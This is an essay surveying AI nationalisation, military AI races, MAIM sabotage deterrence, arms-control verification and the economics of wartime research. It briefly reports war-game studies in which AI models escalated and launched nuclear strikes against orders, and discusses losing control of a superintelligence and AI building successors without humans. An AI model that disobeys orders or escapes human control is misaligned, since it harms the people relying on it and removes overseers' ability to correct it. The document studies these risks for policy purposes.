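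The difference is that few manufacturers in 1940 would have risked their own money on bomber plants, whereas investors now pay for data centres because they expect to sell AI to civilians. If those sales disappointed, AI companies might want the state as an owner for the same reason that wartime manufacturers did. The government would get a poorer asset, though, since chips lose value much faster than a steelworks does. The arsenal comparison therefore supports state ownership of some frontier compute more strongly than Pham intends.

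### Why companies might keep their lead

The big technology companies already plan to spend far more on AI than Congress is likely to. Belfield adds that governments borrowed heavily for the world wars, and to a lesser extent for the financial crisis and Covid-19, but refused to borrow trillions for clean energy, and he expects politicians to treat AI more like clean energy. People who expect a government project reply that AI will come to cost more than the companies can afford, and Belfield accepts that a trillion-dollar cluster using a fifth of American electricity would probably need state involvement. Negative cash flow at some of the largest companies gives that reply some support. A war would also weaken Belfield's comparison, because governments have borrowed most during wars.

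Researchers might refuse to work for the state. Belfield writes that protection against foreign spies can involve citizenship rules, checks on finances and private lives, permission to travel abroad, bans on personal devices, and cramped rooms without windows. He expects this to hurt recruitment and slow down research. AI companies also pay staff largely in shares, which a ministry could not offer. One reply is that the threat of theft makes the same security necessary at private companies. Belfield partly agrees, since he thinks companies will adopt such measures only if the government requires all of them to. In that case, many of the researchers who would leave a state project because of its security rules would also leave a private company.

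Selling current models helps companies pay for the next ones. A secret state laboratory would have no such income, though Aschenbrenner thinks a joint venture could sell civilian versions. In 2026, however, Anthropic gave only selected partners access to its Mythos model because the model was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that a developer that does this has conceded the main premise behind state control, although this does not make full nationalisation imminent. According to Ya Libnan, by late November many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed that their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models. If they are right, companies will have to fund their strongest models by selling weaker ones, and the commercial argument for private development will be much less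 convincing.

Government procurement is slow. Belfield's partnership would have to commit to the next generation of chips, because other buyers would already have ordered the current one. Supporters of a government project point to emergency powers. Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had top priority for scarce materials, and a DX rating would give similar priority to orders for AI supplies. Such powers speed up deliveries, but officials still have to decide what to order. Slow procurement is also a problem if the state remains a customer, since its armed forces could end up with outdated models.

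### What would count against each version

The customer version would be wrong if the US government gained and used the power to stop a training run, block a release or decide who could use a developer's compute. Buying more services or holding shares without special rights would not refute it. The evidence so far mostly favours this version, since no new law grants such a power.

The Congress elected in November 2026 could change that. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks there may be broad support for requiring companies to protect their model weights from theft before training more powerful models. Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but overriding a presidential veto takes 290 and 67. Congress is also likely to investigate the government's shareholdings, though some Democrats may prefer to use them. The Cato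 Institute's *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40* quotes a former Biden administration official who sees the stakes in the AI supply chain as "an important point of leverage" for a future president.

Thierer's prediction that state involvement will stifle innovation is harder to test. According to Mint, the government's stake in Intel was recently worth about $41 billion, more than four times what it cost. This gain is only weak evidence against the prediction, because a share price can rise without innovation and the government has little say in how Intel is run.

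The steering version would be wrong if the government merged the leading developers into one programme, because that would show that contracts and vetoes were too weak. It would also be wrong if companies could still refuse the government's demands without penalty after a serious crisis. Grogan's version would also be wrong if the armed forces continued to rent closed models on the suppliers' terms for their most sensitive work.

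## The view that a military race for AI defeats itself

The writers discussed so far disagree about who will build frontier AI, but most take competition with China for granted. Others think a military race would be a mistake for both countries, because each government's attempt to protect itself would leave both less safe.

### The security dilemma

Suppose two states, A and B, distrust each other but neither wants a war. A fears cyberattacks, so it builds a large computing site to train AI that can find weaknesses in A's own networks. The same AI could find weaknesses in B's networks, and B can't tell from outside which use A intends. B builds a bigger site and plants software that could shut down A's site. A finds the software, takes it as proof of hostile intent, puts air defences around its site and speeds up its work. Both have now spent a lot of money, each has a reason to strike first,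 and both are less safe than before.

Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) argues that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when states can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI clearly meets the second condition, since a cluster of chips looks the same whatever its owner trains on it. Whether AI favours attackers is less clear, because a model that finds flaws in software also helps defenders repair them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC is based, more likely to end in war.

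### Deterrence by sabotage

In early 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, proposed using this fear as a deterrent. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, predicts that any great power would sabotage a rival's project to build superintelligence before it succeeded, by anything from covert interference with a training run to a physical attack on the data centre. If every government expects that response, none has much to gain from starting such a project.

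They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being hit first. The two are only loosely alike, because under nuclear deterrence states threaten to retaliate for an attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten to strike before a project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They most want to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers and might turn a small lead into an overwhelming one.

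The theory is both a forecast that states will threaten sabotage anyway and a recommendation that they organise those threats to keep the peace. Delaney reviews it mainly as a forecast in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*. He and Peter Wildeford doubt that the United States or China could gain a decisive lead, since the two are probably only months apart. They also doubt that governments would have the foresight to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursion could widen a gap of months very quickly, and that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it.

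The threat can keep the peace only if each government can track its rival's progress and stop it in time, and the rival does not respond to a limited attack with war.

Satellites can find the sites but can't show whether the researchers inside have handed their work over to the models. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think the arrangement is stable only while governments can see into each other's projects. Security would have to be good enough to keep advanced AI from terrorists but poor enough to let foreign states watch and interfere. That range is narrow, and companies that followed Harris and Harris's security advice would exceed it.

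Timing is a further difficulty. David Abecassis, giving his own views in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), thinks recursion could take only days or weeks, too fast for a rival to react. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. Nobody has observed a case that would settle this. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), a commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr for the think tank RAND, raises the opposite danger, that poor intelligence could lead a government to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this but say it applies to any race for superintelligence. Even if they are right, MAIM still has to reduce the danger.

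Stopping a project looks easier, at least for now. Frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, and their supply chains are fragile. The cheap attack that former special forces operators described to Harris and Harris is consistent with this. But owners can improve their defences. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats of missile strikes and would be dangerously unstable.

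According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the RAND commentary also questions whether the threat would deter anyone, since a government would lose its project whether it gave it up or a rival destroyed it, and so might as well carry on. They reply that the threat would still force the government to spend money on protection, push it toward less risky methods and expose its intentions. They also doubt that any state would press on whatever the consequences. The effects in their first reply would delay a project rather than deter a government from pursuing it, and their second reply assumes that the threat would eventually make governments stop, which is what the critics dispute.

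The hardest condition to meet is keeping the conflict limited. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to agree on a ladder of responses and to begin with the mildest. The RAND commentary calls threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act, but that argument is unlikely to persuade a government whose data centre has just been destroyed. They concede that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' models. Their comparison with Iran is not reassuring either, because Iran attacked data centres in the Gulf in 2026 (see "What war does to data centres and chip supply").

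Critics also object that MAIM sets no clear line that projects must not cross. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can work. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. But a laboratory could automate its research without any outward sign, while everyone would notice a national blackout.

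Two contributors to the RAND commentary have each helped develop an alternative that would make countries harder to hurt. A government that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack to prevent it. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War's nuclear rivalry.

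### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions used to support racing count against it. It accepts two assumptions for the sake of argument, without claiming that either is true. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. The second is that governments understand this and act rationally to survive.

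If both are true, an American project threatens China's survival, and China may attack before the project is finished. The United States could avoid this only if China did not understand the stakes, could not see the project, or expected to win the race. If China did not understand the stakes, there would be no race to win. China would probably see a project of this size. If China expected to win, the race would be close, and the United States would lack the comfortable lead that was supposed to leave time for safety work. China might also steal the research, which would let it keep pace and leave the United States with little gain. If it can't steal the research, it has more reason to use force.

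Katzke and Futerman argue that even if the project avoids a war, an AI able to overwhelm every army could also overwhelm its makers if they lost control of it. A decisive lead would require a very sudden jump in ability, leaving little time to develop methods of control. A controllable system would still give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their own country. Aschenbrenner trusts American institutions to restrain them, but a race would require secrecy and haste, which make that harder.

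The argument is much weaker if AI improves gradually, because rivals could then keep up and nobody would gain a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this and distinguish a race to superintelligence from the broader American aim of staying ahead in technology. Their case is therefore stronger against Aschenbrenner than against someone who wants better military software than China has.

People who think a race is inevitable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. They illustrate it with these payoffs, where higher numbers are better:

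| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 10, B 10 | A 0, B 2 |
| **A races** | A 2, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will hold back. A's expected payoff is 10*p* if it holds back too, and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, if it races. Holding back is better when *p* is above one in nine, so A needs only modest confidence that B will hold back. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could be far from perfect and still support an agreement.

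The numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, A should hold back only if it thought B more likely than not to do the same. If A valued winning alone at 12, racing would be better at any value of *p*, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. This second case applies to a president who expects to win quickly and keep control of the result. The dispute is therefore mostly about how dangerous victory would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence.

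### Checking an agreement

Arms control often fails because inspectors can't see enough to catch cheating without also learning military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think a treaty on AI in general would fail for this reason, since civilian and military uses look alike and are spread throughout society. They are more hopeful about a treaty limited to superintelligence, because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites could see, and governments could keep military systems in other buildings, away from inspectors.

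This argument is weaker because companies may use a large data centre to run experiments or serve customers as well as to train models, so a satellite image can't show whether the owner is training a superintelligence. Inspectors would need access to computing records or to devices on the chips. Katzke and Futerman propose on-chip monitoring, outside audits and whistleblower protection, but think political will is the larger obstacle.

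Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, are less confident about the technology. They work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which belongs to the US government, and use nuclear treaties as their model. One treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Experts built a detector that told the two apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable measurement that would reveal a dangerous AI model before it did harm. They add that private companies lead AI development and that models change faster than diplomats negotiate.

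They suggest that it may be too early for treaties that limit military AI. Governments could start with confidence-building measures, which reduce suspicion through openness and cooperation without setting limits. Nuclear arms control has also become a weaker precedent because New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

Barnett and Scher would build the means of stopping AI development before governments agree to use them. They call this an "off switch", meaning the technical and legal machinery to monitor frontier AI and enforce restrictions on it, and they hope it will lead to a worldwide halt. They compare four possible futures by risk:

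| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful regime that becomes permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US government AI project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light government involvement | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the judgements of two researchers who think the present course will probably end in human extinction. They rate the risk of war the same under mutual sabotage as under an American project, though they expect sabotage to slow AI development. They also admit that a halt would be hard to implement and would delay AI's benefits.

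### The fear of losing the lead

The usual reply is that China won't slow down if the United States does. Katzke and Futerman's own payoffs partly support this reply, since a state that holds back alone gets nothing. That is a good argument against one side holding back alone, but it does not rule out an agreement between both. How much a country would lose by pausing also depends on the kind of lead it has. American companies have far more chips than Chinese ones, but if their models are only months ahead, a six-month pause could erase their lead in models while leaving their lead in chips mostly intact.

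Lobbyists have also invoked China to support a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. An article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, quotes them and responds that AI competition has no finish line. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) adds that a country that develops advanced AI after its rival may still pull ahead later if it copes better with accidents and misuse. This argument is weaker if the first country gains a decisive advantage within months.

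### Restraint and rivalry in the autumn of 2026

In the autumn of 2026 leaders of the main American AI developers called for a slower pace. On 22 November Wang published an essay on X warning that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. At the end of the month Amodei proposed letting the government block training runs, and OpenAI proposed shared limits. Companies face a smaller version of the states' problem, since a developer that slows down alone may lose customers to its competitors. This may be why Amodei and OpenAI's leaders asked for rules or limits that would bind their competitors too.

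President Trump refused the call for restraint. According to an opinion piece in Talking Points Memo, he argued that the United States could not "stifle" AI because it was ahead of China and had to stay there. Supporters of a race would predict this objection. Yet Trump also agreed to discuss the risks with China. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com report, quotes the statements that both governments issued after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. The two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's new name for AI, while the Chinese government still called it AI.

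In November, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that Bessent planned to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi were to meet for the third time that year.

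After the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included the agreement. It also does not mention a formal session of the dialogue, although the governments had promised an exchange by November. In Shenzhen, Trump also repeated his opposition to international rules that would "control or stifle" the technology.

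So far the dialogue is a confidence-building measure of the kind Fujimoto and Benz recommend. The text the governments published in September does not limit training or provide for inspections, so it gives each side little new reason to believe the other is holding back. The incident channel could still prevent a mistake. If an American AI system accidentally broke into a Chinese network, for example, a quick warning might persuade Beijing that it was not an attack.

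American policy also doesn't fit the assumptions that supporters of a race share with Katzke and Futerman. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips but, according to VOA, allows some sales of Nvidia's H200 under licence. A government convinced that superintelligence would soon decide the balance of power would be unlikely to let its rival buy chips that could help build it. Trump called the technology "almost completely good". If he believes that, he has less reason to fear a Chinese victory or to make concessions for an agreement that would prevent one.

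The understanding on military decisions addresses a more immediate danger. Fujimoto and Benz describe simulated crises in which researchers had AI models play national leaders. All five models in a 2024 experiment escalated, sometimes suddenly, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. A 2025 study of 12 newer models had similar results, including strikes launched against orders. Simulations can exaggerate what armed forces would allow. But Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments specify which decisions must remain with people. In his account, Bessent does not specify those decisions.

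## Whether war and military research speed up technology

People who expect a government AI project often cite the Manhattan Project. Those who would leave AI to companies reply that officials get in the way of innovation. The Second World War is a good test of both claims because the US government funded little research before the war and a great deal during it, and kept records that economists can analyse. The war clearly brought some technologies into use years early, but economists still disagree about whether it made American industry as a whole more efficient.

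Until 1940, federal research money went mostly to agriculture. Universities relied on foundations and industry, and many academics feared that public money would restrict their freedom. In June 1940, as France collapsed, the engineer Vannevar Bush persuaded President Roosevelt in a fifteen-minute meeting to set up a committee of civilian scientists to work on weapons. A year later, the committee became the core of a larger agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which Bush also ran. OSRD signed more than 2,200 research contracts, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars, according to Gross and Sampat's *America, Jump-Started* (2023). At the height of the war, government-funded research produced nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the pre-war share.

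The OSRD hired universities and companies to do research. Its staff asked the armed forces what they needed, chose researchers for each problem and helped get the results into production. In *The roots of US innovation clusters* (2024), an American Economic Association interview, Bhaven Sampat says this coordination was important in its own right because the country's research groups had no formal way of working together.

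### Radar

Radar locates aircraft and ships by sending out radio waves and timing the echoes. Britain, Germany and the United States each developed it in secret during the 1930s, and by 1939 a chain of British coastal stations could detect aircraft more than 100 miles away. These early sets used long waves, which required large aerials. Engineers knew that shorter waves, called microwaves, would allow a set small enough to fit in an aircraft. The best American microwave source produced only about one watt, but the cavity magnetron from Birmingham produced thousands of watts.

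British scientists showed a magnetron to Bush's committee in September 1940. The committee had no authority to run a laboratory, so in October it gave a contract to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which had space, a few scientists with microwave experience, and an airport and the sea nearby for tests. The new Radiation Laboratory had a misleading name to hide its purpose. Its staff grew from about 30 physicists in December 1940 to nearly 4,000 people in August 1945. They designed radar sets that aimed anti-aircraft guns, let bomber crews see the ground through cloud, and helped ships and aircraft navigate. Companies manufactured most of the sets. The laboratory's designs accounted for about $1.35 billion of American wartime spending on radar, nearly half the total.

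All four wartime effects occurred. The magnetron was at least close to a new invention, the laboratory developed it quickly, and factories produced the resulting equipment in large numbers. The war also took scientists away from other work. According to Gross and Sampat, OSRD research had involved 78 per cent of leading American physicists by the autumn of 1941. MIT claimed in 1946 that the laboratory had advanced its field by 25 years in five. Nobody can check that figure, and MIT was judging its own work, but the acceleration was large. The US Army had given up on microwave radar in 1936 for lack of a strong enough source, but its gunners and bomber crews were using microwave radar within four years of the magnetron's arrival.

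### Penicillin

By 1941 the Oxford team had shown that penicillin could cure infections in mice and a few people. The mould produced so little of the drug that the team recovered some from patients' urine to use again. Team members Howard Florey and Norman Heatley took the mould to the United States that summer. Scientists at an Agriculture Department laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, increased the yield by feeding the mould a waste product of starch-making, and later found a better strain on a mouldy melon. Companies moved production from shallow containers to deep, stirred tanks, which Pfizer already used to make other chemicals. The OSRD coordinated medical research, while the War Production Board, which controlled scarce materials, helped companies equip their plants. American output rose more than 300-fold between 1943 and 1945.

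Companies achieved much of this increase in penicillin output by adapting existing methods. The OSRD also backed a rival plan to make penicillin by chemical synthesis, without the mould. Despite early enthusiasm, chemists never produced useful quantities during the war, and a chemist at MIT completed a practical synthesis only in 1957. Extra money and urgency helped much more with fermentation, where researchers could raise yields step by step.

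### The Manhattan Project

The German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium atoms in December 1938, and physicists in several countries soon saw that a bomb might be possible. Albert Einstein warned Roosevelt in 1939, but American research stayed small until 1941. The Office of Scientific Research and Development managed the early work. The army took over construction in 1942 and put Leslie Groves in charge that September. In December a team under Enrico Fermi in Chicago achieved the first controlled nuclear chain reaction. The army tested a bomb in New Mexico in July 1945, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August.

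The project cost about $2 billion in the money of the time and employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944. Three sites did most of the work:

| Site | Chosen | Task | Reasons for the location | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | September 1942 | Separating uranium for a bomb | Electricity from Tennessee Valley Authority dams; river water; ridges between the plants to limit an accident; few residents | About 63% |
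| Hanford, Washington | January 1943 | Making plutonium in reactors | Cold river water; electricity from large dams; distance from cities in case of an accident | About 21% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | November 1942 | Designing and assembling bombs | Isolation for secrecy and explosives tests; distance from the coast; a school with usable buildings | About 4% |

The Manhattan Project's two production sites took more than four-fifths of its money, although the laboratory at Los Alamos is the best-known part. The production sites needed electricity and water, as a large data centre does, but the designers did not have to work near them. "Where frontier AI would be developed in wartime" considers whether AI work could be divided between sites in the same way.

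Scientists discovered fission before the war, but the bomb was a wartime invention. The Manhattan Project also built an industry to make the bomb's materials. Much of the project's speed came from a willingness to waste money. Nobody knew which way of producing bomb material would work, so its director, Leslie Groves, paid for several at once. Builders started the largest plant at Oak Ridge before engineers had a working version of the filter it depended on. When copper was short, the Treasury lent the project more than 13,000 tonnes of silver for its magnets. A private company would have struggled to justify such risks or to obtain the materials.

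### What the research contracts left behind

These cases can't show what would have happened without the war. Gross and Sampat come closer by comparing places and technologies that received different amounts of OSRD money. They divided American patents into clusters, each consisting of one area of technology in one county. For each cluster they calculated the OSRD share, meaning the fraction of patents filed between 1941 and 1948 that came from OSRD research. Their main equation is, in simplified form,

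ln(patents) = cluster effect + year effect + *b* × ln(OSRD share).

The cluster effect removes lasting differences between clusters, and the year effect removes changes that affected all of them. Gross and Sampat estimate *b* separately for each year from 1931 to 1970. Each year's estimate measures how far clusters with a larger OSRD share had pulled ahead of those with a smaller share since 1930.

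Before 1940, patenting grew at similar rates in the clusters that would do more OSRD research and those that would do less. Clusters with more OSRD research pulled ahead during the war, lost ground when it ended, and then grew faster for the next two decades. Relative to pre-war levels, a cluster with twice the OSRD share of another had about 20 per cent more patents a year by 1960 and 30 per cent more by 1970. By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters produced 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD patents. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where MIT is, electronics patenting rose nearly 30-fold during the war, then fell, and by 1960 was ten times its pre-war level.

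The OSRD did not choose its contractors at random. Nearly half of its money went to MIT, Harvard and the California Institute of Technology, whose leaders all held senior posts in the agency. Gross and Sampat reply that the favoured clusters were ahead before the war but not pulling further ahead. They add that the OSRD chose projects to help win the war, with little regard for long-term promise. For example, it put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets because it thought rockets would matter only in later wars. These points answer much of the objection, but electronics might have boomed after the war whoever paid for the early research.

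Cold War spending could also explain the lasting growth, since federal money kept going to many of the same places. Gross and Sampat tested this by adding each cluster's share of government-funded patents after the war to their calculation, and the estimated effect of the OSRD did not change. The effect was also similar in clusters with high and low postwar government funding. New companies started up, others moved in, and local companies switched to the funded technologies. The OSRD's own contractors and patents that cited its inventions did not account for most of the growth. Gross and Sampat conclude that wartime research brought together enough skilled people and companies to attract more, a process economists call agglomeration.

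Their test covers government research funding better than government purchases. If a company paid for its own research because it expected the air force to buy the result, the work would appear as private in the patent data. The evidence therefore shows that the clusters could grow without continued research grants, but not that they could have grown without military customers.

The gains were also confined to the 5 per cent of counties that had produced the most patents in the 1930s, and were mainly in electrical and electronic technology. Patenting declined in lightly funded clusters, so some of the growth elsewhere may have come from research moving there. Gross and Sampat looked for a national effect by comparing American patents with British and French ones. After the war, American patenting rose by over 40 per cent relative to the other two countries in the technologies the OSRD had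 funded most heavily, compared with technologies it had not funded. This is good evidence that the war turned American invention toward electronics and communications, but weaker evidence that Americans invented more overall.

A wartime AI programme that copied the OSRD would have less to gain from concentrating researchers and equipment, because frontier AI companies have already brought together researchers and chips at enormous expense. In 1940 the United States had few microwave researchers, and no company was paying to gather them in one laboratory. A wartime programme could still change what AI researchers worked on and what the chips were used for.

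### What happened in the factories

The economic historian Alexander Field concludes that US factories became less productive during the Second World War. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023) estimates that total factor productivity in manufacturing, the output from each unit of labour and capital combined, fell by 1.4 per cent a year over that period, or about 9 per cent in total. For 1941 to 1945, Field puts the fall at 5.1 per cent a year. Productivity had risen by about 3 per cent a year between 1929 and 1941.

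He answers his critics in Field (2025), *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*. His calculation is

productivity growth = output growth − 0.7 × labour growth − 0.3 × capital growth.

He relies mainly on comparing 1941 with 1948 because he regards both as peacetime years. When Pearl Harbor was attacked in December 1941, the government had spent barely 5 per cent of what it would spend on defence from 1940 to the end of the war.

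Field gives three reasons for the decline. Manufacturers had to switch suddenly to new products and then switch back. Shortages led them to hoard materials, and production stopped and started as supplies ran out. Japan cut off most supplies of natural rubber, and German submarines attacked the tankers that carried oil to the north-east.

The cost of building a given ship or aircraft fell as workers gained experience, which led many historians to believe the opposite. Field accepts that costs fell but disputes the conclusion. When a factory switches from B-24 bombers to the larger B-29, which cost about three times as much, costs fall during each production run, yet the factory may be no more efficient at the end of the second run than at the start of the first. Most of what its workers have learned also becomes useless when the government stops ordering bombers.

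Field and his critics disagree partly about how to price munitions, which took up about 40 per cent of manufacturing in 1944 and had no ordinary market price. If a B-29 was worth three B-24s, its higher price reflected more output, but if part of the difference was inflation, output grew less and productivity looks worse. An official price index developed in the 1970s shows falling prices for military goods, which would make wartime productivity look better. Field distrusts the index, and he admits that his figures for the war years are less certain than those for 1941 to 1948. He says the economist Robert Gordon, who credits wartime production with lasting gains in efficiency, remains unconvinced.

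The 1941–48 figure depends heavily on how one counts machinery. Field includes government-built war plants and estimates that manufacturing capital grew by 6.75 per cent a year, but many of those plants were poorly suited to making civilian goods. If useful capital grew by only about 2 per cent a year, his formula would show no fall in productivity. However, output per hour of labour, which does not depend on how he counts machinery, hardly grew in his data. A large wartime gain is therefore unlikely, and the plants that nobody could use properly after the war were a real loss.

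Rockoff (2025), in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, accepts most of Field's account but suggests that the war gave engineers confidence and made managers more willing to pay for research. His example is his father, a rubber chemist who advised the War Production Board and filed an average of 0.8 successful patent applications a year before the war, 0.5 during it and 1.8 between 1946 and 1960. Rockoff could find no specific wartime lesson in the later patents and thinks the increase was probably due mainly to the growth of his father's company, so the example fits Field's account at least as well as Rockoff's.

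Field's result and Gross and Sampat's can both be true because they measure different things. Field measures the efficiency of all manufacturing up to 1948. Gross and Sampat count patents in particular places and technologies up to 1970, and most of the growth they found began in the 1950s. Research was also a very small part of the war effort compared with weapons production, so the war could have advanced electronics by years while making the average factory less efficient. The two studies do disagree about the long post-war boom. Gross and Sampat think wartime research may help explain it, whereas Field thinks American industry had most of the foundations in place by 1941. Neither study measures how much wartime inventions added to later economic growth.

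Field's work matters most for claims that a war would increase the production of AI. If the government ordered companies to build unfamiliar military systems, there would probably be delays, and some of what the companies learned would be useless after the war. Chips would be easier to redirect than a car factory, since the same data centre can run civilian and military models. The people who build and maintain those models would take longer to adjust.

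### Military research in war and peace

Ruttan (2006), in *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?*, argues that six technologies would each have reached civilian users much later without military support: aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the internet and space systems. He particularly stresses military purchases, because large early orders let manufacturers learn to make a new product cheaply. In the late 1940s, for example, Boeing doubted that early sales of a jet airliner would cover the cost of developing it. An air force contract for a refuelling aircraft solved the problem and led to the 707.

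Other examples in Ruttan's work show that military support isn't always necessary. Private companies developed electric power on their own. Foundations, universities and civilian agencies paid for decades of biotechnology research, and American and Soviet defence agencies later had to turn to civilian laboratories for expertise.

Military demand can also determine which version of a technology becomes standard. The nuclear power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, was the first in America to use a type of reactor that the navy had chosen for submarines. Reactors cooled by ordinary water soon became the industry standard, and experiments with alternatives had largely ended by the mid-1960s. Safety, health and environmental concerns stopped the industry's expansion by the end of the 1970s. The navy's early choice left less time to test other designs, though Ruttan does not show that any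 of them would have done better.

In 2006 Ruttan thought military purchases were unlikely to produce another revolutionary technology "in the absence of a major war". He also thought private companies could not take over this role, because they rarely wait decades for a return. Frontier AI fits his first forecast better than his second, since companies now pay for most of it. But those companies benefited from AI research that the Pentagon had funded since the early 1960s. The section "What military money did for computers, 1940 to 1993" covers semiconductors and computers.

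Government-funded research can increase private research, even though the two may compete for the same scientists. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) used data on industries in many rich countries and on individual French companies. It found that a 10 per cent rise in government-funded research led to a 5 to 6 per cent rise in privately funded research, which raised productivity. Companies in the same industry abroad also did more research. Because governments may favour industries that are already growing, the paper based these estimates on predicted changes in defence research, which depend more on national military policy than on the prospects of any one industry.

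This is the strongest evidence here that defence research usually adds to civilian research instead of replacing it. But the result is an average and may not hold where the state pays for only a small part of the work. If companies spent 100 times as much as the government, the same percentages would mean that each extra public dollar led to at least $50 of private spending, which is hard to believe. In a war, the government and companies might also compete for the same scarce chips and engineers. Extra public money would then raise prices or take resources from existing projects.

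### The cost of secrecy

Military research can help civilian companies only if they learn about it. During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret. It lifted most of the orders when the war ended. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) compared companies that received many of these orders with the rest and found that they moved their patenting into other technologies, an effect that lasted until at least 1960.

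Gross found that some companies responded to wartime patent secrecy by ceasing to patent for a time. The response was strongest among companies that had no part in the wartime research effort and so had less to gain from it. Later inventors were less likely to cite patents that had stayed secret for a long time. Secrecy also delayed commercial use, but it seems to have kept sensitive technology out of public view.

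The end of secrecy probably helped the post-war clusters. The Radiation Laboratory published 28 volumes on its work, which became standard references in electronics. A government AI project that kept its methods secret for decades might advance its own models without helping the rest of the field. Governments usually keep such work secret to stop a rival from catching up, so they would have to choose between protecting their lead and letting other researchers build on the work.

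### Costly failures and the V-2

People remember radar and the atomic bomb more readily than projects that wasted money. This bias affects Ruttan's argument in particular, because he starts with six important technologies and asks how the armed forces helped them. He acknowledges that military technologies were extremely expensive and that in most cases nobody had calculated whether they were worth the cost. The bias is less of a problem for Gross and Sampat, who collected every OSRD contract, including those for failed projects. But they studied only one agency, in a country that won the war and escaped heavy bombing.

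Germany's V-2 was a technical achievement but a very poor use of resources. The German army began paying for rocket research in the early 1930s, and in October 1942 engineers under Wernher von Braun ran the first successful test of a long-range ballistic missile. From September 1944 German troops fired about 3,000 V-2s, mostly at London and Antwerp. The rockets killed roughly 5,000 people, and at least 10,000 prisoners are thought to have died making them. Each rocket carried about a tonne of explosive, so the whole campaign delivered some 3,000 tonnes, less than British bombers dropped on Dortmund in a single day in March 1945.

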